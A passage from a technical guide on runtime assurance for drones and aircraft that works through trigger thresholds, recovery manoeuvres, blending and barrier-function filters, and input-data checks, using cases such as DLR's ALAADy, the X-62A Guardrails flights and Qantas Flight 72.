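| Completion of recovery | The manoeuvre continues until the aircraft will no longer cross the bound | 3.2 s |

In the 2017 edition, the response time is the sum of the first three delays, which is 0.8 seconds here. The recovery time is the sum of all four, or 4.0 seconds. The designer repeats the calculation for every recovery function because a parachute and a turn take different amounts of time and so need different trigger thresholds.

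The designer may then add a safety buffer for whatever the calculation leaves out, such as position error and gusts. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues reproduce an error budget from an RTCA standard that shows one way to size such a buffer. The budget is for a system that checks another aircraft's reported position against a second sensor. It lists six errors, each between 69 and 185 metres, that come from position measurements or late data.

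Adding the six errors gives 846 metres. The standard takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 367 metres. The smaller figure is reasonable if the errors are independent, because they are unlikely to all be large in the same direction at once. If one fault could cause several of the errors together, 367 metres is too small.

### A drone flying straight at a geofence

Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres per second straight at the fence, and its recovery function is a level turn at a bank angle of 45 degrees. The trigger distance is:

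*d* = *Vt* + *V*²/(*g* tan φ) + buffer

*V* is the speed, *t* is the response time, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and φ is the bank angle. The first term is the distance the drone covers before it starts to turn, 20 × 0.8 = 16 metres. The second is the radius of the turn, because a drone heading straight at the fence gets one radius closer before it is flying parallel to the fence. The tangent of 45 degrees is 1, so the radius is 400/9.81, or about 41 metres. The trigger threshold is therefore about 57 metres from the fence, before any buffer is added.

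Multiplying the speed by the full recovery time would give 80 metres instead. That is too cautious, because only part of the drone's motion during the turn is toward the fence.

Doubling the speed more than triples the trigger distance:

| | 20 m/s | 40 m/s | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in 0.8 s | 16 m | 32 m | 2 times |
| Turn radius at 45° | 41 m | 163 m | 4 times |
| Trigger distance before any buffer | 57 m | 195 m | 3.4 times |
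| Recovery time | 4.0 s | 7.2 s | 1.8 times |

The turn radius grows with the square of the speed, so it is the largest part of the trigger distance at high speed. Faster electronics would noticeably shorten the slow drone's trigger distance, since the delay accounts for 28% of it. At 40 metres per second the delay accounts for only 16%, and a steeper turn would help more. Banking at 60 degrees would cut the radius from 163 to 94 metres, but the wings would have to carry twice the drone's weight.

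Wind can matter as much as any of these factors. With a 6 m/s wind blowing toward the fence, the drone flying at 20 m/s airspeed covers 21 metres during the delay. It then has to turn about 107 degrees before it stops getting closer to the fence, which takes another 62 metres. The trigger distance rises from 57 to 83 metres, so a threshold set without accounting for wind would let the drone cross the fence by 26 metres.

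A threshold computed from average delays instead of worst-case ones fails in a similar way. Suppose the response usually takes 0.8 seconds but takes 1.5 seconds when a position message arrives late and the computer is busy. At 20 m/s, the drone travels an extra 14 metres in those additional 0.7 seconds, so a 10-metre buffer is not enough. Tests can easily miss this error because the recovery works almost every time.

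### Static or dynamic thresholds

A static threshold stays at a fixed distance from the bound. It has to suit the worst permitted case, so a drone that can fly at 40 m/s needs a threshold 195 metres from the fence even when it flies slowly. A dynamic threshold changes with the aircraft's speed, heading or other conditions. Auto GCAS uses a dynamic threshold because it repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began recovering immediately.

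The choice between a static and a dynamic threshold affects how much space the drone can use. If the drone has to stay inside a square field one kilometre across, a static threshold 195 metres from each side leaves 37% of the field for the network to fly in. At 20 m/s, a dynamic threshold would leave 78%.

However, a dynamic threshold depends on accurate data. If the drone flies at 40 m/s and its sensors read the speed 10% low, the monitor calculates a trigger distance of 161 metres instead of 195 and acts 34 metres too late. ASTM warns that dynamic thresholds may be imprecise and may need an extra margin. A static threshold is easier to verify and needs only position data, but it still assumes a maximum speed. At 50 m/s, the drone would need 295 metres instead of 195, so an assured component also has to enforce the speed limit.

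A static threshold is a sensible first choice where there is plenty of room. A dynamic threshold takes more work to verify, but that work is easier to justify where a static one would rule out most of the useful space.

### Monitor the aircraft or the function

Monitoring the drone's position and speed works whatever the cause of the problem, because a bad command from the network, a stuck control surface and a gust all move the drone toward the fence. However, the monitor can't detect a bad command until it has affected the drone.

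Monitoring the network's commands can catch a problem sooner. It works well for commands that are wrong in any situation, such as a bank angle beyond what the drone can fly. But whether a command is dangerous usually depends on the situation. A 45-degree right turn is harmless in the middle of the field and dangerous beside the fence, so the monitor still needs the drone's position and has to predict where the command would take the drone. Monitoring only the commands would also miss a drone that drifts in the wind while the commands look normal.

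For some functions, a monitor that tracks the aircraft's motion would detect a problem too late or not at all. Torens and colleagues describe a function that warns of nearby traffic, using positions that other aircraft broadcast. A false warning doesn't affect the aircraft's flight until a person or system acts on it, so their monitor checks the broadcast data. Among other tests, a broadcast position must agree with a second sensor to within a quarter of a nautical mile in range and 200 feet in altitude. Depending on the result, the system can suppress warnings or allow only certain types of avoidance manoeuvre.

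For a neural network that steers a drone, the position monitor should come first, because the hazard depends on where the drone goes. A check on the network's commands can add some warning time, but the designer should not count on that time when computing the trigger distance unless they can show that the check catches every dangerous command.

### ALAADy's geofence

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) had to work out such distances for ALAADy (Automated Low Altitude Air Delivery), whose unmanned aircraft would carry up to a tonne of cargo beyond the pilot's sight. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2026) describes ALAADy's RTA system. The complex function consists of navigation, mission management and flight control. The monitor checks the geofence, the planned flight path, the aircraft's stability and its radio link. One recovery function hands control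 to a safety pilot, and the other terminates the flight.

DLR set the limits using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method that scales the safety requirements for a drone to the risk of its operation. The drone normally stays in the innermost of SORA's nested zones, the flight geography. If it leaves, a contingency procedure is meant to bring it back. If it also leaves the surrounding contingency volume, an emergency procedure begins, which for ALAADy means terminating the flight. The drone then has to come down within the ground risk buffer, which surrounds the contingency volume.

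In F3269's terms, the outer edge of the contingency volume is the trigger threshold for termination, and the outer edge of the ground risk buffer is the predefined bound. ALAADy's monitor draws a line between the drone's two most recent positions and checks whether it crosses any side of the fence. The monitor therefore acts just after a crossing, which is acceptable because the room for recovery lies outside the fence. For the village drone, the fence itself was the bound, so the room had to be inside, and a monitor that acted only after a crossing would have left no room to recover.

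Schirmer tested in simulation whether the buffer was wide enough, because terminating real flights is expensive. The simulated aircraft reached the fence while turning left, turning right or flying straight, at altitudes of 60, 100 and 140 metres. The wind ranged from calm to a strong breeze of 12.4 m/s and pushed the aircraft outward.

The gyrocopter, whose unpowered rotor is spun by the air flowing through it, terminates its flight by cutting its engine and setting its controls to a fixed position, then spirals slowly down. Its buffer was 1,200 metres wide, but it still landed outside in a few runs with strong wind. The worst case was straight flight toward the fence with a tailwind, which kept the gyrocopter from settling into its spiral. Two fixed-wing designs came down by parachute and stayed within a 400-metre buffer in every run.

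The simplest SORA rule makes the buffer as wide as the aircraft's height above the ground, which would have given at most 140 metres. The gyrocopter results show that such a rule can make the buffer far too narrow when recovery takes a long time.

Schirmer gives two remedies: widen the buffer, or ban flying in such wind or at such speed. Schirmer prefers the wider buffer if a safe route still fits inside the fence, but widening the buffer can leave no such route. In one test area, contingency and risk buffers totalling 320 metres left a usable route. When one buffer was widened, bringing the total to 400 metres, the flight area split at a narrow point and no route connected the start to the destination.

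The parachute results look better, but they depend on a parachute that works at these heights. *Unmanned Cargo Transport According to SORA* (2025), a conference abstract on later DLR flights, reports that conventional parachutes are unsuitable for low-altitude operations, which it defines as below 500 feet (about 152 metres). Every altitude that Schirmer simulated is below that limit. Until DLR finds a suitable parachute, this part of the flight has a monitor but may have no working recovery function, so it would fall outside RTA coverage.

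Flight evidence covers only part of the system. DLR's *National Experimental Test Center for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) reports that the demonstrator gyrocopter had begun flight tests, but automatic flight and the safety monitor were still to come. The follow-on project flew a converted gyrocopter between 2022 and 2024 and tried out its emergency procedures. Schirmer also reports a flight test of the geofence monitor running on a chip with a guaranteed execution time, which removes one source of uncertainty from the decision delay. But the landing distances come from a simulator that is not formally qualified as a certification tool, and Schirmer says someone would have to verify its results by hand.

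Data from real terminations would help. NASA (2020) terminated the flights of two small drones equipped with its Safeguard geofence system to see how they fell, and used the data to predict the fall path. Two falls can reveal a badly wrong model, but they provide little evidence about the worst case.

### When several monitors disagree

A drone usually needs more than one monitor. Hook and Skoog argue that several simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify than a single "mother of all" monitor. Their design has separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft and airspace boundaries, among others. These monitors can recommend conflicting manoeuvres at the same time, such as a left turn to stay inside a boundary and a right turn to avoid another aircraft.

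Hook and Skoog's arbitrator, which they call the "Moral Compass", selects the recommendation with the highest consequence at stake. It puts protecting people before protecting the aircraft, and protecting the aircraft before completing the mission. This is a good rule when the hazards are equally close, but it ignores timing. A possible collision 30 seconds away would outrank a fence crossing two seconds away, even though the drone has time to turn away from the fence first and then avoid the other aircraft. The 2017 edition of F3269 advised designers to consider differences in recovery time as well as in outcome.

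Arbitration also affects the trigger distance. The 57 metres in the earlier example was calculated for a drone that can turn as soon as the fence monitor triggers. If the traffic monitor can first hold the drone on course for two seconds, the fence threshold has to move 40 metres further from the fence. Designers must therefore calculate thresholds for combinations of hazards, which quickly becomes difficult as the number of monitors grows. Nagarajan and colleagues list arbitration among the problems that need more research.

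### False alarms and rapid switching

An early trigger gives the recovery more room, but it also interrupts the complex function more often. ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable false alarm rate and set the threshold to meet it. A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several bad measurements in a row. Torens and colleagues say the monitor's design must allow for this delay. If the monitor takes ten measurements a second and waits for three bad ones, it acts 0.2 seconds after the first, so the drone flying at 20 m/s needs another 4 metres.

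The response should also fit what the alarm means. In one of Schirmer's flight tests, a monitor checked that a drone stayed within 10 metres of its planned path and reached each waypoint within 30 seconds. The drone stayed within the path limit throughout the mission, but it reached one waypoint late and missed the last by more than the permitted 5 metres. A message to the operator was the right response to these alarms, because terminating the flight would have brought down a drone that was flying safely.

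Control can also switch rapidly back and forth between the complex function and the recovery function, which ASTM calls chattering. A dynamic threshold makes this likely. Once the recovery turn has brought the drone parallel to the fence, the drone is no longer getting closer, so the trigger distance shrinks to just the buffer. The monitor then returns control to the network, which may immediately turn toward the fence again. If the drone banks at 45 degrees, it gets about 6 metres closer before a second recovery turn makes it parallel again, and the cycle can repeat.

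The usual solution is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. The monitor could wait until the drone is at least 100 metres from the fence and has been flying away from it for several seconds. The buffer should still be wide enough for one such reversal, because the network may also turn the wrong way during the 0.8 seconds before the first recovery begins.

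## Choose the recovery action and the way control changes hands

A trigger threshold ensures safety only if the recovery action works from every state in which the monitor may trigger it. The designer therefore has to choose a recovery action, prove which states it works from, and decide whether it takes over at once or gradually. The designer also has to decide whether and when the complex function gets control back.

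### What a recovery function must guarantee

A recovery function must bring the larger system to a safe state from every state in which the monitor may select it, without crossing a predefined bound on the way. A system that is still inside its bounds at takeover may already be unable to avoid crossing one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time.

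Engineers therefore distinguish the allowed set, which contains every state within the bounds, from the recoverable set, which contains only the states where the recovery still works. Suppose a car is at distance *d* from a wall, approaches it at speed *v* and can brake at a rate *a*. Its stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), so it is in the recoverable set when:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*) ≥ 0

At 20 m/s, the car needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². The safety margin *h* is positive inside the recoverable set, zero at its edge and negative outside.

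The property that makes such a set useful is forward invariance. A set is forward invariant under a controller if a machine that starts in the set, and runs under that controller, never leaves it. In symbols, with *x*(*t*) as the state at time *t*, the set *S* is forward invariant if:

*x*(0) ∈ *S* ⇒ *x*(*t*) ∈ *S* for all *t* ≥ 0

The car's recoverable set passes this test under full braking. The distance shrinks at rate *v* and the speed falls at rate *a*, so the margin changes at rate −*v* + *va*/*a*, which is zero. The margin therefore stays constant, so a car that starts braking with a margin of three metres stops three metres from the wall.

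Whether a set is forward invariant depends on the controller and on what the machine can physically do. If worn brakes deliver only 5 m/s², the same car needs 40 metres to stop before the wall. A set is control invariant if at least one controller can keep the machine inside it within the machine's physical limits.

The guarantee also has to cover every bound, not just the one that triggered the recovery, because a turn away from a fence may lead into a hillside. One simple way is to compute the margin to each bound and use the smallest. Some dangers don't appear in the machine's motion. Hobbs and colleagues mention a robot physically connected to another machine, where a sudden escape manoeuvre could damage both. They suggest an interlock monitor that blocks the manoeuvre in such conditions, but the designer then needs another recovery action for when the two are connected.

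### Simulate the recovery ahead of time

The car has a formula for its recoverable set, but an aircraft with many state variables usually doesn't. Methods for computing the set in advance become impractical as the number of variables grows, or they give a set much smaller than the real one. Instead, the onboard computer can repeatedly simulate the recovery from the current state, as Auto GCAS does. The recoverable set is then implicit, meaning the computer can check whether the current state is inside the set without having a description of its boundary.

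A simulation has to stop after some time *T*, and a path that is safe for *T* seconds could still cross a bound a second later. The simulated path must therefore end in a backup set, a small set of states where the machine can stay indefinitely. A car can park, a quadrotor can hover and an aeroplane can circle. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* gives the formula:

*h*_I(*x*) = min{ min over 0 ≤ θ ≤ *T* of *h*(φ_b(θ, *x*)), *h*_b(φ_b(*T*, *x*)) }

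*S* = {*x* : *h*_I(*x*) ≥ 0}

Here φ_b(θ, *x*) is the predicted state after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, starting from *x*. The first term is the smallest margin to any bound during the manoeuvre. The second is *h*_b, the margin by which the machine is inside the backup set at the end. If both are at least zero, the machine stays within the bounds until it reaches the backup set and can remain there, so *S* is forward invariant under the backup manoeuvre.

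The delivery drone flies at 20 metres per second and turns with a radius of 41 metres. If we ignore its response delay, it can recover when heading straight at the fence from 50 metres away, because the turn brings it no closer than 9 metres. From 35 metres, it would cross the fence by 6 metres. But a drone flying parallel to the fence at that same distance can recover easily, because it only has to turn away. An implicit set accounts for such differences in heading automatically.

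The backup set needs as much scrutiny as the manoeuvre. In still air, the drone can keep circling without getting any closer to the fence than those 9 metres. In a 6 m/s wind blowing toward the fence, it drifts 77 metres during each 12.8-second circle, so circling at a fixed bank angle is no longer safe. The drone would need a holding pattern that corrects for wind.

A longer simulation can reach the backup set from more states, which enlarges the recoverable set, but it gives errors in the model and the sensor data more time to build up. The computer checks only separate points on the path, so the designer needs small time steps or an extra margin in case the path crosses a bound between two points.

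Adding manoeuvres also enlarges the recoverable set. The F-16's Auto GCAS has one manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues report that the related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine, and that experimental ground-avoidance designs for small drones and cargo aircraft may consider three or more. A popular rule is to wait until only one workable manoeuvre is left and then fly it. This interrupts the complex function as little as possible, but leaves no alternative if that manoeuvre goes wrong.

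The planner that proposes a recovery path need not be trustworthy if a trustworthy monitor checks the path. In one scheme that Hobbs and colleagues describe, an unverified planner proposes recovery paths and a monitor tests each one. The machine keeps the latest path that passed and flies it if the planner fails to find another. The planner could even be a neural network. Under F3269, the monitor and the software that flies the stored path would still have to be assured. A stored path can also become unsafe if another aircraft moves into it.

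### Full switching

Once the recoverable set is known, the simplest way to intervene is to pass on the complex function's command unchanged or replace it completely. Let *F*(*x*, *u*) be the predicted state one control cycle after command *u*. With *u*_des as the complex function's command and *u*_b as the backup's, the rule is:

*u*_act = *u*_des if *F*(*x*, *u*_des) ∈ *S*, and *u*_b otherwise

If the designer has computed *S* in advance, the check takes very little computation. If *S* is implicit, the computer simulates one recovery per cycle. Either way, safety depends on how well the model predicts the machine's motion under the backup.

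Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, built a switch of this kind for a 1:10-scale racing car. They trained a small neural network to mark which states are recoverable, then used a solver to prove that the marked set is forward invariant under the backup controller. A neural network inside the monitor would normally be hard to justify, but this one has only two hidden layers of 32 units, so the solver could check it over the whole range of states. In operation, the car needs no optimisation or lengthy simulation.

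In five simulated runs with randomly placed obstacles, the ordinary controller crashed every time and the backup controller, driving alone, crashed four times. The system that switched between them never crashed. A backup that often crashes on its own can still make a car safe because a recovery function has to work only from the states in which the monitor selects it. The same switch later helped a physical car get around six obstacles on a track it had not driven before.

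Five runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence. The switched system could also brake when the predicted state fell outside the verified set, so braking may partly explain the lack of crashes. The backup controller steered 58% of the time on average, which is a lot for a controller meant only for exceptional cases. The ordinary controller was a standard path follower, not a learned one. No model matches a real car exactly, but the proof assumes that a learned model of the car under its backup controller does.

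The typical failure of full switching is an abrupt takeover, sometimes followed by chattering. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make passengers uncomfortable, as in a car whose only intervention is full braking.

### Blending

Blending replaces the sudden change with a weighted average of the two commands:

*u*_act = (1 − λ)*u*_des + λ*u*_b, with λ = e^(−β max(0, *h*_I))

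The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and reaches 1 at the edge of the recoverable set, where the margin is zero and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how early the backup starts to contribute. If the margin is in metres and β is 0.1, the backup's share is 5% at 30 metres and 37% at 10 metres.

Blending takes about as much computing as switching with an implicit set, because the computer simulates one recovery per cycle and then takes an average. It also depends on the model in the same way. The guarantee requires the backup to have full control at the edge of the set, so the margin must allow for any delay in the aircraft's response.

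Averaging two sensible commands can produce a bad one. If the network commands a hard right turn and the backup commands an equally hard left, an equal blend flies the aircraft straight ahead, possibly at the fence. As the margin shrinks, the backup's share grows and the aircraft turns left, but later than it would have under full switching. The blend can also oscillate near the limit, as the network steers the aircraft toward the limit and the backup steers it away.

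### Filtering with control barrier functions

A filter looks for the smallest change to the command that keeps the machine safe. Its main tool is a control barrier function, a safety margin *h* with a rule about how fast it may shrink. The rule is ḣ ≥ −γ*h*, where ḣ is the rate of change of the margin and γ is a positive constant. Far from the limit, the margin may shrink quickly. Close to the limit it may shrink only slowly, and at the limit it may not shrink at all. In each control cycle, the filter solves:

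minimise ‖*u* − *u*_des‖² over the available commands *u*, subject to ḣ(*x*, *u*) + γ*h*(*x*) ≥ 0

Suppose a vehicle's command is its speed toward a wall and the margin is the distance *d*. The margin shrinks at the commanded speed, so the rule allows any speed up to γ*d*. If γ is 0.5 per second, the limit is 5 m/s at 10 metres from the wall and 1 m/s at 2 metres. The filter therefore leaves a request for 3 m/s unchanged at 10 metres but cuts it to 1 m/s at 2 metres.

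This example also contains the common mistake of assuming that the vehicle can change speed instantly. At 80 metres the rule allows 40 m/s, but a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 100 metres to stop from that speed. The function *h* is a valid control barrier function only if, everywhere in the safe set, some command within the machine's physical limits satisfies the rule. In other words, the set must be control invariant. Finding a large set with this property is the main difficulty, so a designer who uses a filter must still prove that an escape exists.

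Filtering usually needs the most computing of the three methods. Good solvers handle its optimisation, a quadratic program, quickly, but the computer must also calculate how the margin changes with every state variable. If the margin comes from a simulated recovery, this means calculating how a small change in each starting variable would alter the predicted path. With eight state variables, that adds 64 quantities to track through the simulation. Filtering also relies on the model more directly than the other methods, because it uses the model to decide exactly how much of each command to allow.

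A filter typically fails when two limits conflict and no command satisfies both. McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, tested a filter that had to keep a small spacecraft's sensor away from the Sun, its battery charged, its antenna toward Earth, its temperature acceptable and its rotation slow. They let the filter relax the antenna limit, but set a very high penalty so that it would do so only when there was no other solution. This is a sensible way to decide in advance which limit to relax.

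The filter succeeded in 98.32% of 5,000 simulated runs and failed in 84. That many failures is high given that the simulations had no sensor noise or outside disturbances, no controller was trying to push the spacecraft past its limits, and violations of the antenna limit did not count as failures. The sensor's limit around the Sun was violated most often, in about half of the failed runs.

When the solver found no solution, the simulation passed the original command through unfiltered. If a learned controller issued the commands, this would leave the untrusted function in control when the safety system could not correct them. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for this case, and F3269 would require an assured recovery function.

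### Which method to choose

| | Full switching | Blending | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command that reaches the machine | The complex function's or the backup's | A weighted average of the two | The nearest command that satisfies the limits |
| Computing in each cycle | A check against a stored set, or one simulated recovery | One simulated recovery | An optimisation, plus path sensitivities if the set is implicit |
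| What the model must predict | The next state and the path of the recovery | The path of the recovery | How each command changes the margin, plus the path of the recovery if the set is implicit |
| Typical failure | Abrupt takeover, chattering | Oscillation near the limit | No command satisfies every limit |

Hobbs and colleagues compared switching and filtering on a simulated vehicle accelerating toward a wall. The vehicle could use nearly the same range of positions and speeds with either method. Filtering was slightly more cautious, but it intervened more smoothly.

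Full switching is a good first choice for a learned controller because engineers can test the recovery by itself, and once it starts, the network's commands can't affect it. Blending and filtering make more sense when a machine has to work near its limits for long periods, because repeated full takeovers would stop it from doing its job.

Switching is also the easiest to fit into F3269, because the standard's RTA switch passes on exactly one output. Hobbs and colleagues say the 2021 edition makes filtering designs possible too. A designer could treat the blend or filter as a recovery function. But a recovery function may use only assured data, so the network's command would have to go through the input manager first.

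### The Guardrails flights on the X-62A

The most demanding flight tests of blending took place on the X-62A from 9 to 20 September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (March 2026) describes 14 test points over five flights from Edwards Air Force Base, using a system called Guardrails. The system supervised a human pilot rather than a learned controller. Andrew Singletary, the paper's lead author, also runs 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety technology for robots.

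Guardrails took the pilot's pitch and roll commands, blended them with a backup manoeuvre and sent the result to the flight controls. The backup was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. It can deal with both a fence and an altitude limit because it turns the aircraft around without climbing or descending. Guardrails handled load factor more simply, by cutting off any command outside the range from 0.2g to 4g.

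Guardrails predicted the turn using a model with eight variables: three angles, the position in three dimensions, the roll rate and the load factor. The model represents the jet as a point with no angle of attack or sideslip. In the model, roll rate and load factor follow their commands with a simple lag, and there is no wind.

The pilot's task was to try to break the limits.

| Test | What the pilot did | Result |
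|---|---|---|
| Load factor, 0.2g to 4g | Pulled hard on the stick, asking for far more than 4g | The measured load factor overshot the limit by a fraction of a g |
| Altitude, 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling and then the floor | The jet stayed within both, with some bouncing near the limits |
| Fence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll into it for about 25 seconds | The jet turned and flew along the fence |
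| Fence and floor | Flew at the fence in a shallow descent to reach both limits together | The jet banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
| All limits together | Attacked the fence repeatedly, in one test for 10 minutes | The jet respected the fence and floor, with small load-factor overshoots |

In one of the combined tests, the jet banked to 75 degrees to stay clear of the fence. A level turn at that angle needs 3.9g, so the manoeuvre used almost all of the permitted 4g. Later in the test, the pilot turned hard back toward the fence while descending to the floor. Guardrails blocked the turn but let the pilot pull up, because pulling up was safe.

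The paper reports success on all 14 test points, but even these small overshoots would count as failures if 4g were a predefined bound under F3269. The overshoots happened because Guardrails limited the commanded load factor and the real jet responded less smoothly than the model. In a certified system, the 4g limit would have to be below the true bound by at least the size of the overshoot. The paper suggests adding such a margin or improving the model of the controls.

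Blending caused the bouncing near the altitude limits. As the pilot kept pushing, the backup's share of control rose and fell, and the jet moved gently up and down. A stronger backup response would have reduced this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limit. There is much less reason to make that compromise with a learned controller. Guardrails also activated quite far above the floor. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly because nothing in the system controlled airspeed.

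Leaving out wind matters more for the fence than for altitude. At 200 m/s and a 60-degree bank, the jet would take about 18 seconds to turn parallel to the fence. In that time, a 20 m/s wind could push it about 370 metres closer than the model predicts. The tests show that the simplified model was good enough on those days, but they don't show that it would be good enough in a strong wind.

Fourteen successes are also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 19% per test point. A pilot trying to break the limits is a good test, but a network could make the oscillation worse because it can reverse its command in every control cycle, while people move a stick fairly smoothly. According to the paper, Guardrails can also supervise AI controllers, and the X-62A can already fly with such controllers, so testing Guardrails with one on that aircraft would be an obvious next step.

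To the team's knowledge, the flights are the first use of a control-barrier-function method on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Strictly, the team tested blending based on a safety margin, without the optimisation that a filter would run. They chose blending because it avoids the heavy computation of path sensitivities.

### A person as the recovery function

Nagarajan and colleagues describe the standard's two examples of a person as a recovery function, which rely on that person to very different degrees. In one, a machine-learning autopilot keeps learning in flight. The pilot is only a backup to an automatic recovery, and can intervene by disengaging the autopilot or taking hold of the controls.

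The experimental aircraft has a neural network that learns how the real aircraft differs from the model its designers used, and the safety pilot has to respond to whatever goes wrong. This is common in flight tests, where the pilot is trained, alert and expecting trouble. Those conditions are hard to maintain in routine service, especially if the network works well for months at a time.

The F-16 that Auto GCAS saved over Arizona shows that a warning cannot help a pilot who is unable to respond. The student flying it was unconscious. As the jet dived, an automatic voice called "altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. The instructor radioed the student at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, making all three calls within about four seconds, based on the jet's average rate of descent. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call.

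The designer can calculate how much room to allow for a given delay, even though one incident can't show how long people usually take to respond. If a remote pilot takes five seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and act, the drone flying at 20 m/s covers 100 metres before it starts to turn. The trigger distance, before any buffer, rises from 57 to 141 metres at that speed, and from 195 to 363 metres at 40 m/s.

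A person is a reasonable recovery function when there is plenty of time to respond, such as when a drone slowly drifts off its route in open country. When time is short, an automatic function should make the machine safe and then hand control to the person, as the X-62A's safety trips do. The designer also has to count a sleeping pilot or a lost radio link as a gap in run-time assurance coverage.

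### Temporary and terminal recovery

A temporary recovery removes the immediate danger and then gives control back. A terminal recovery ends the operation, as when ALAADy brings its aircraft down. Hobbs and colleagues describe a third option, a reversionary controller, which takes over and finishes the task more simply and perhaps less well. For a delivery drone, these could mean turning away from the fence and letting the network continue, opening a parachute, or flying home under a basic autopilot.

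The choice between a temporary and a terminal recovery depends on the consequences of a false alarm. An unnecessary turn delays the drone by a few seconds, while an unnecessary parachute landing may mean losing it. It therefore makes sense to try a temporary recovery first and use a terminal one if that fails, provided there is enough room for both. For many ground robots, a terminal recovery causes little disruption because they can just stop, though stopping doesn't help a robot that needs power to stay upright.

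Engineers call a recovery unlatched if control returns as soon as the triggering condition ends, and latched if it returns only after a separate release condition is met. The release condition can be a fixed time, a particular position or speed, a computer restart, or a decision by a human operator. Guardrails is effectively unlatched, because the backup's share of control fell almost to zero within moments when the pilot turned away from a limit.

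Returning control quickly suits a pilot who knows why the aircraft turned and can choose another course. A learned controller may head for the fence again, so the release condition should depend on why the monitor acted. If a gust pushed the drone toward the fence, the network can resume once there is enough room. If the network sent impossible commands or steered the drone toward the fence, the drone should fly home under its basic autopilot, because getting clear of the fence doesn't fix the cause.

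The monitor often can't distinguish these cases because it tracks only where the drone is going. A practical compromise is to return control to the network after the first recovery and latch after the second or third in the same flight. The right number of recoveries before latching depends on how much room each one uses and how often the network triggers them in testing.

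## Protect the monitor from false data

A proof that a recovery works assumes that the monitor's data describe the real aircraft. If they don't, a certified monitor can fail to act when it should or take over from a controller that is flying safely. In certified airliners, automatic functions acting on false data have injured more than a hundred people and contributed to two crashes that killed 346. Designers can easily overlook the danger of an unwanted takeover because they tend to think of intervention as the safe choice.

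### The input manager and its checks

F3269 classes data, like components, as assured or unassured. ASTM defines an input manager that accepts both kinds, checks them and passes only assured data to the monitor and the recovery functions. A designer can therefore use a cheap satellite receiver with no aviation paperwork, as long as the input manager can reliably check the receiver's positions.

Four kinds of check are common, and each has a typical blind spot.

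| Check | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Reject an angle of attack of 80 degrees in cruise | A wrong value that is plausible |
| Self-test | A sensor detects a fault in its own memory | Any fault that the test's designer did not foresee |
| Comparison of similar sensors | Reject the one sensor in three that disagrees | The same fault in two sensors |
| Dynamic consistency | Compare the change in position with a separately measured speed | An error that grows slowly |

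Dynamic consistency takes the most work because it needs a model of how the vehicle can move. Suppose the delivery drone near the village has a satellite receiver and a radar that measures its speed over the ground. Over any period *T*, the change in the reported position should match the distance that the radar speed implies:

|*p*(*t*) − *p*(*t* − *T*) − *vT*| ≤ *e*_p + *e*_v*T*

Here *p* is the position from the receiver and *v* is the average velocity from the radar. The tolerance on the right combines the normal error in the change of position, *e*_p, with the normal error in velocity, *e*_v, which adds up over time. If these errors are 3 metres and 0.5 m/s, a sudden 30-metre jump fails the check immediately.

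A slow drift is harder to catch. If the reported position drifts at 1 m/s, the error grows by only 0.2 metres between readings taken five times a second, far below the 3.1-metre tolerance. Comparing readings ten seconds apart catches this drift, because it has reached 10 metres and the tolerance is only 8. But a drift of 0.4 m/s goes undetected however far apart the readings are, because it is smaller than the normal error in the speed. After two and a half minutes the position is wrong by 60 metres, more than the 57-metre trigger distance for a drone flying at 20 m/s. To guard against such a drift, the designer needs a second source of position or a limit on how long the drone may fly without one.

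The check works only if the two measurements are independent. Most satellite receivers output speed as well as position, but a fake signal can corrupt both so that they still agree. Data that pass the check can also be wrong by as much as the tolerance, so the designer has to include that error in the safety buffer.

The designer must also decide what happens when data fail a check. The input manager can briefly hold the last good value, switch to another source or mark the data as invalid. If it marks the data as invalid, the monitor needs a recovery that works without them. Holding the last good value can be unsafe, as it was part of the design that failed on Qantas Flight 72.

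### Spikes from one faulty unit: Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began to send false values. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), concludes that the unit was probably labelling the value of one measurement as another. The unit marked the resulting angle-of-attack spikes as valid. Two minutes later the flight control computers pushed the nose down, which threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 seriously.

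The computers compared the angles of attack from all three units and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two suddenly deviated, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next sample as valid. They ignored a unit for the rest of the flight if it stayed wrong for more than a second, but not after a short spike. This logic handled a single spike well but failed when a second spike was present exactly as the 1.2 seconds ran out.

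The ATSB reports the values that Airbus used to reproduce the first pitch-down in simulation. The faulty unit gave 50.6 degrees and a healthy one gave 2.3, so the average jumped to about 26 degrees. That triggered both the stall protection and a separate function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed. Together they moved the elevators by 10 degrees, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' sticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

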